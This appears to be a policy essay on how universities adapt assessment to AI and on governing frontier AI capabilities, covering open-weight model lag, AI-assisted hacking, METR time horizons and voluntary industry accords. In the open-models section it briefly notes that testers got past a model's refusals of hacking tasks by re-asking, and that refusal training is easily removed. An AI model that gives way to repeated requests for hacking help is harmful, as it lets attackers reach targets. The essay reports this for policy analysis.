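On paper, universities have changed a good deal. AI appeared in about one in ten of the agency's external reviews in 2023 and in more than half in 2025. In 2026, 65% of students said their assessments had changed because of AI, up from 32% two years before. Over the same period, the share who thought their university had a clear policy rose from 63% to 81%.

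Students in the focus groups were still confused. Within the same degree, one module leader might allow a use of AI that another treated as misconduct, and students on joint degrees had to follow two departments' rules. *The Perfect Storm* describes students who had to satisfy both the rules and the person marking the essay. Inconsistency between modules, tutors and faculties was the most frequent concern about AI in the agency's reviews.

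This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy and leaves the daily work to its staff. Some variation is justified, for example between a programming course and a poetry course. But many staff also had little training or avoided the subject. Detailed rules went out of date quickly, and committees were slow to approve new ones.

Many universities now attach a form to each assignment on which students state how they used AI. Ansari found that universities valued these forms, but limited evidence suggested that many students did not complete them. Students told the QAA that they were reluctant to admit even permitted use because they feared how a tutor would react. Some scientists also stay silent when journals ask about their use of AI.

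Some students said they knew people who added mistakes to their honest work so that it would look human. Others resented classmates who broke the rules and were never caught. One recalled asking friends how long an assignment had taken and hearing, "oh, four minutes". The QAA saw a tension between universities moving away from detection and students wanting an effective deterrent. Secure assessment could satisfy both, since it makes some kinds of cheating much harder without requiring anyone to accuse students because of how they write.

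### The case against the examination hall

Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026) reported that the OfS was urging universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams. Within a week, Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, said a return to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'*, 2026). She thought such exams were a poor test of students' skills.

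Chirikov objects that a supervised test covers only what students can do in a few hours, while universities also try to teach them to work on a problem for weeks, by drafting, failing and starting again. If only the exam counts, teachers may stop teaching students to do this longer work. The two-lane model partly answers the objection, because long projects remain in the open lane. But the university then has to decide how much those projects count. If they carry a large share of the marks, the degree still depends on work that AI might have done, and if they carry none, busy students may not do them.

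Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, fears that staff will use the regulator's advice as an excuse to stop setting coursework, which helps students learn as well as measuring what they know. He points out that the OfS report uses the word "traditional" only once, and that the regulator also wants assessments that resemble real work. His reading is fair, but a lecturer with too much marking may remember the headline about exams rather than the caveats.

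Oral examinations avoid some of these problems, because an examiner can ask a student about a long project and follow up a vague answer. STOC's explanatory videos for conference papers have a similar aim but allow no questions. Oral examinations can, however, disadvantage students who stammer, are deaf or become extremely anxious when speaking, and participants in the QAA's research worried that oral formats would exclude people. The usual reply is to adjust the format for such students, for example by giving them more time or the questions in writing. A university should make the adjusted format equally secure, or it will create a new way to cheat.

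Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, add that confidence in speaking depends partly on schooling, so students with more practice at academic discussion start with an advantage. Universities seldom teach the skill. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey told them that some departments had introduced oral tests without changing their teaching: "They're assessing it, but they're not teaching it." Examiners can ignore verbal polish when marking, as some at the London School of Economics do, but students still have to speak well enough to show what they know. Wright and Ji want universities to let students practise and get feedback long before an oral exam counts.

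Cost may limit the change more than any of these arguments. Suppose a course has 300 students and two examiners question each of them for 15 minutes:

300 × 0.25 × 2 = 150 hours

Marking 300 essays at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. The department would also need rooms, and staff in the QAA's round tables doubted they could find either the rooms or the time. Questioning a random tenth of the class would take less time, and the chance of being chosen might deter some cheating, but the university would have checked only those students.

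Some courses already assess students partly through conversation. On a master's programme at the University of Manchester, supervisors log about five hours of discussion with each student, and the student's responses to supervision count towards the mark. This works for small groups whose teachers know them but would be hard to copy in a lecture course of 300.

Taylor notes in *AI versus the universities* that supervised exams are also unpopular with students, whose fees universities need, and that some students who now pass would fail them. One leading university recently considered supervised exams and decided against them, partly because it had advertised the degrees as coursework-only.

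## Frontier AI capabilities that spread faster than rules

A frontier capability is something only the most advanced AI models can do at a given time, and it rarely stays at the frontier for long. Rules for it are hard to write because nobody has a list of the people who download AI models and run them on their own computers, whereas a university knows which students to call into an examination hall. Some of the people who want the capability also have no licence, employer or reputation to lose.

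### How a capability spreads

A new capability usually reaches the public first through a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own servers. The developer charges for each request and can shut a customer's account. The price then falls as the developer and its rivals release cheaper models that do the same work. Some months later, another developer publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), run it on private machines, alter it and pass it on.

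Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first matched it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

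In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Estimates for hacking are mostly longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models in the summer of 2026 and found them four to seven months behind, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made that estimate for a newer model. FutureSearch mentions an American government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two models AISI tested, eight months behind.

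AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its own tests the gap has narrowed. The other estimates use different tests and can't confirm this. All the estimates count from the day a closed model went on sale, but its developer may have had the ability earlier, so they may understate the lag. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag.

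Open models are also cheap to run. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task, while Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model released five months earlier, cost $12.50. The largest open models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, block it and ban the person responsible. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses those controls. Developers can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

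### Automated hacking

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their computers, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers take software that security testers built to probe their clients' networks and connect it to an AI model, which then runs the attack. The NCSC said costs had fallen largely because this software was easy to get and attackers could combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission.

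These AI tools search exhaustively, learn at once from failed attempts and don't tire. An AI agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But the tools exploit old weaknesses and give a typical attacker no ability he couldn't have acquired before. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, at least until someone builds quieter ones. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

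The report gives no count of attacks, and organisations may have looked harder for AI after a month of alarming news, but its judgement comes from an agency that handles serious incidents. The timing also matters for anyone hoping to write rules in response. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws AI was helping to find. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September, so the trend was probably about two months old before officials could describe it publicly.

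On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had by then solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built for hacking tests, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. If open models lag the frontier by as much as before, anyone will be able to download one with this ability by about mid-2027. That date is a guess, because AISI warned in the summer that it could not predict from its estimate of the lag whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

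### What happens in 20 months

The American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI, 20 months after ChatGPT came out. Free, downloadable models can match a new frontier capability in four to seven months, so this could happen three to five times in that period.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers another way to compare the speeds. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Twenty months contain 20 ÷ 3.6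 ≈ 5.56 doublings, and

2^5.56 ≈ 47

If a committee began work when AI could do one-hour tasks, it would publish when AI could do tasks of about 47 hours, more than a working week.

The figure describes a 20-month delay at today's pace and doesn't measure what happened between ChatGPT and Opinion 512. It is also sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. A doubling time 10% longer would give a 33-fold increase, and one 10% shorter a 72-fold increase. The horizons were less certain than their growth rate.

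A 47-fold longer time horizon does not make AI 47 times as able. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Everyday work is also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because he estimated the horizons from other test scores and had no comparable data from Anthropic, but the details of his method can't easily explain so wide a gap.

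Progress is slower where success is hard to judge. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff thought none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies improve models fastest on work that a computer can grade, such as code and mathematics. A computer can easily check whether a program has broken into a system but not whether a legal argument is good, so METR's trend is probably a better guide to hacking than to legal work.

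Fast progress in AI doesn't make every rule obsolete. A lawyer's duty to check her citations applies whether AI drafted a paragraph or the whole brief, but the whole brief takes longer to check. Suppose checking a piece of work takes her a tenth as long as doing it. She could check a one-hour task in six minutes, but a 47-hour task would take nearly five hours to check, and she would be much more tempted to skip the checking.

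### Restrict access, prepare defences or regulate use

Writers on AI policy disagree about what to do in the months before a capability spreads, and some would rather prevent the spread. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and withhold it or limit access if it crosses a threshold set in advance. The argument for doing this is that release is the last chance to decide. A company can correct a mistake with a closed model by withdrawing it, but nobody can recall an open one.

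A threshold restrains only the developers who adopt it. If one American company holds a model back, a rival may release something similar within months, and the open models that AISI tested came from Chinese developers. Attackers also get around limits on closed models by buying from illegal resellers. Restricting open models would hurt people who use them for some kinds of safety research or to process private data that they can't send to an outside company. A restriction can still be worth having if it causes a delay of a few months and somebody makes use of that time.

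Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to stop a capability from spreading would fail as costs fell, or would need intrusive control over who owns computers. She called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and argued that governments and companies should use it to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), describing measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For hacking, these might be prosecuting people who sell attack services, fixing software flaws, and keeping backups so that a hospital can restore its records.

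Some of this preparation is already happening. OpenAI gave organisations including British banks access to its specialist model GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had more than a thousand in one month. In late October, after a run of serious disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the strain on emergency response teams "seems like the system working".

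But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers who use AI. Epoch AI reported in October that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can (cited in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if his agent crashes the target, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network might shut down a ward. The buffer therefore helps the best-prepared organisations most, and a small clinic may not use it at all.

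The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs this kind of special treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that society should govern it mainly where people use it, as it governs other technologies. A request for a persuasive e-mail looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so defences work better in the mail filter and the browser. They also expected AI to spread slowly through the riskiest kinds of work, because hospitals and courts have to approve it, test it and learn to use it.

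The NCSC's judgement that good practice stops nearly all the attacks strongly supports relying on it, but organisations have known about good practice for years and many haven't followed it. They used to be able to survive poor security because attackers were few and their time was expensive. Institutions do adopt AI slowly, but criminals don't need a committee's approval, so harmful uses can spread faster than useful ones. The two models' success in breaking into a network in AISI's latest test is also a reason to doubt that guarding against familiar weaknesses will be enough for much longer.

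The three positions conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. A restriction creates a delay, and most of the useful work during that delay happens where people use the technology. The positions differ mainly on how much inconvenience to accept for each month gained, which depends on whether anyone can enforce a limit on developers.

### The White House accord

The main US attempt so far to set rules for frontier AI is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls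 are due by 31 January 2027.

This rule for technology already in use was signed nearly four years after ChatGPT came out. It also requires companies to hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit against. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but a company could also choose an auditor who suits it and then argue for standards it already meets.

An audit helps the public only if the auditor can see what matters and report it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that AI was roughly doubling the speed of the company's progress. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and some secrecy is reasonable when publication would spread a capability sooner. But Naam called the redactions irresponsible, since outsiders then have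 to trust a conclusion they can't check. The standards due in January could settle who decides on redactions, and an independent body would be a better choice than the company under audit.

Older industries have tried similar arrangements, with different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, American chemical companies, facing public anger and the prospect of new laws, launched the Responsible Care programme through their trade association. Members promised to follow codes on pollution prevention and other matters, but the programme had no explicit penalties for those who didn't.

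Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions figures that American factories have to report. They found no sign that members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they were slower. Companies chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, King and Lenox had a comparison group, which most evidence on professional rules lacks. Responsible Care looks like a case of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, where organizations adopt formal rules without changing what they do.

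The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute's inspectors, many of them experienced operators, visited every plant and graded it. The chief executives then met in private, where they could see each other's grades, so a bad one was embarrassing. When the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania ignored repeated criticism, the institute put pressure on its board, and the company's top executives left.

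As Rees's title suggests, each company had reason to worry about the worst of the others, because another serious accident at any plant could have closed the whole industry. The companies also had little reason to hide good methods from each other, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. A federal regulator stood behind the institute and could shut a reactor, as it did at Peach Bottom in 1987. Reactors became more reliable in the years that followed, but the institute's effect is hard to isolate because the regulator had also tightened its rules after the accident, and every operator joined, which left no non-members for comparison.

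Like the nuclear operators, the accord's six companies are few and easy to identify, and a disaster at one of them would probably bring harsher laws for all. But they compete directly for customers, researchers and investors, and a safety method that slows a release can cost them money. They need no permission to operate, so no federal body can withdraw it. Unless the standards add a penalty, the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear operators' system. A modest penalty might be enough, such as losing government contracts or having a failed audit published.

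### Developers, deployers and anonymous users

Professional rules worked best where the body knew its members, could take something of value away from them, controlled a checkpoint and could correct errors in time. How far these conditions hold varies widely among the people who make and use AI.

| | Known to the rule-maker? | Something to lose? | Checkpoint? | Can errors be corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
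| Developers of closed models | Yes | Contracts and reputation, but no licence | Before release, if auditors have access | Often, since the company can change or withdraw the model |
| Developers of open models | Usually, though many are abroad | Reputation, but no licence | Before release only | No, once people have copies |
| Deployers, such as hospitals and law firms | Yes | Often a professional licence or accreditation | Sometimes | Depends on the work |
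| Anonymous users | No | Only if the police find them | At the seller of access, or at the target | Rarely |

Deployers are in the best position because professional bodies already govern many of them. Their position is weakest when a system acts before a person sees the result, as Utah's prescription pilot is due to do in its later phases, but the organisation using the system can still switch it off.

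Release is a natural point at which to check a closed model, as submission is for a journal paper. But a journal can refuse a paper, while the accord's auditors may only be able to write a report. A government could require a licence to release the most capable models, as it does for reactors. This would give developers something to lose, but it could also protect the six large companies from smaller competitors who can't afford the process. Abbott would have expected the large companies to favour licensing for that reason.

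Requiring a licence before release would matter more for an open model than a closed one, because released weights can't be recalled, but a national licence has little power over a developer abroad. The companies that host and distribute the weights could still refuse a model that failed a test, though copies would circulate elsewhere.

An anonymous attacker meets none of the conditions that made professional rules work. No code of conduct binds him, and he has little reason to fear punishment. Rules can still apply to the owner of the system he is trying to enter, who is known and often already has a regulator. They can require the owner to ask users for a second proof of identity, remove old accounts and watch for the conspicuous activity that today's attack tools generate. A bar association could treat poor security as a breach of the duty of confidentiality, and a hospital's accreditor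 could ask how quickly it installs fixes. The ABA's 2017 factors for protecting e-mail already include the likelihood of disclosure without extra safeguards, and AI agents that search for forgotten passwords have made disclosure more likely.
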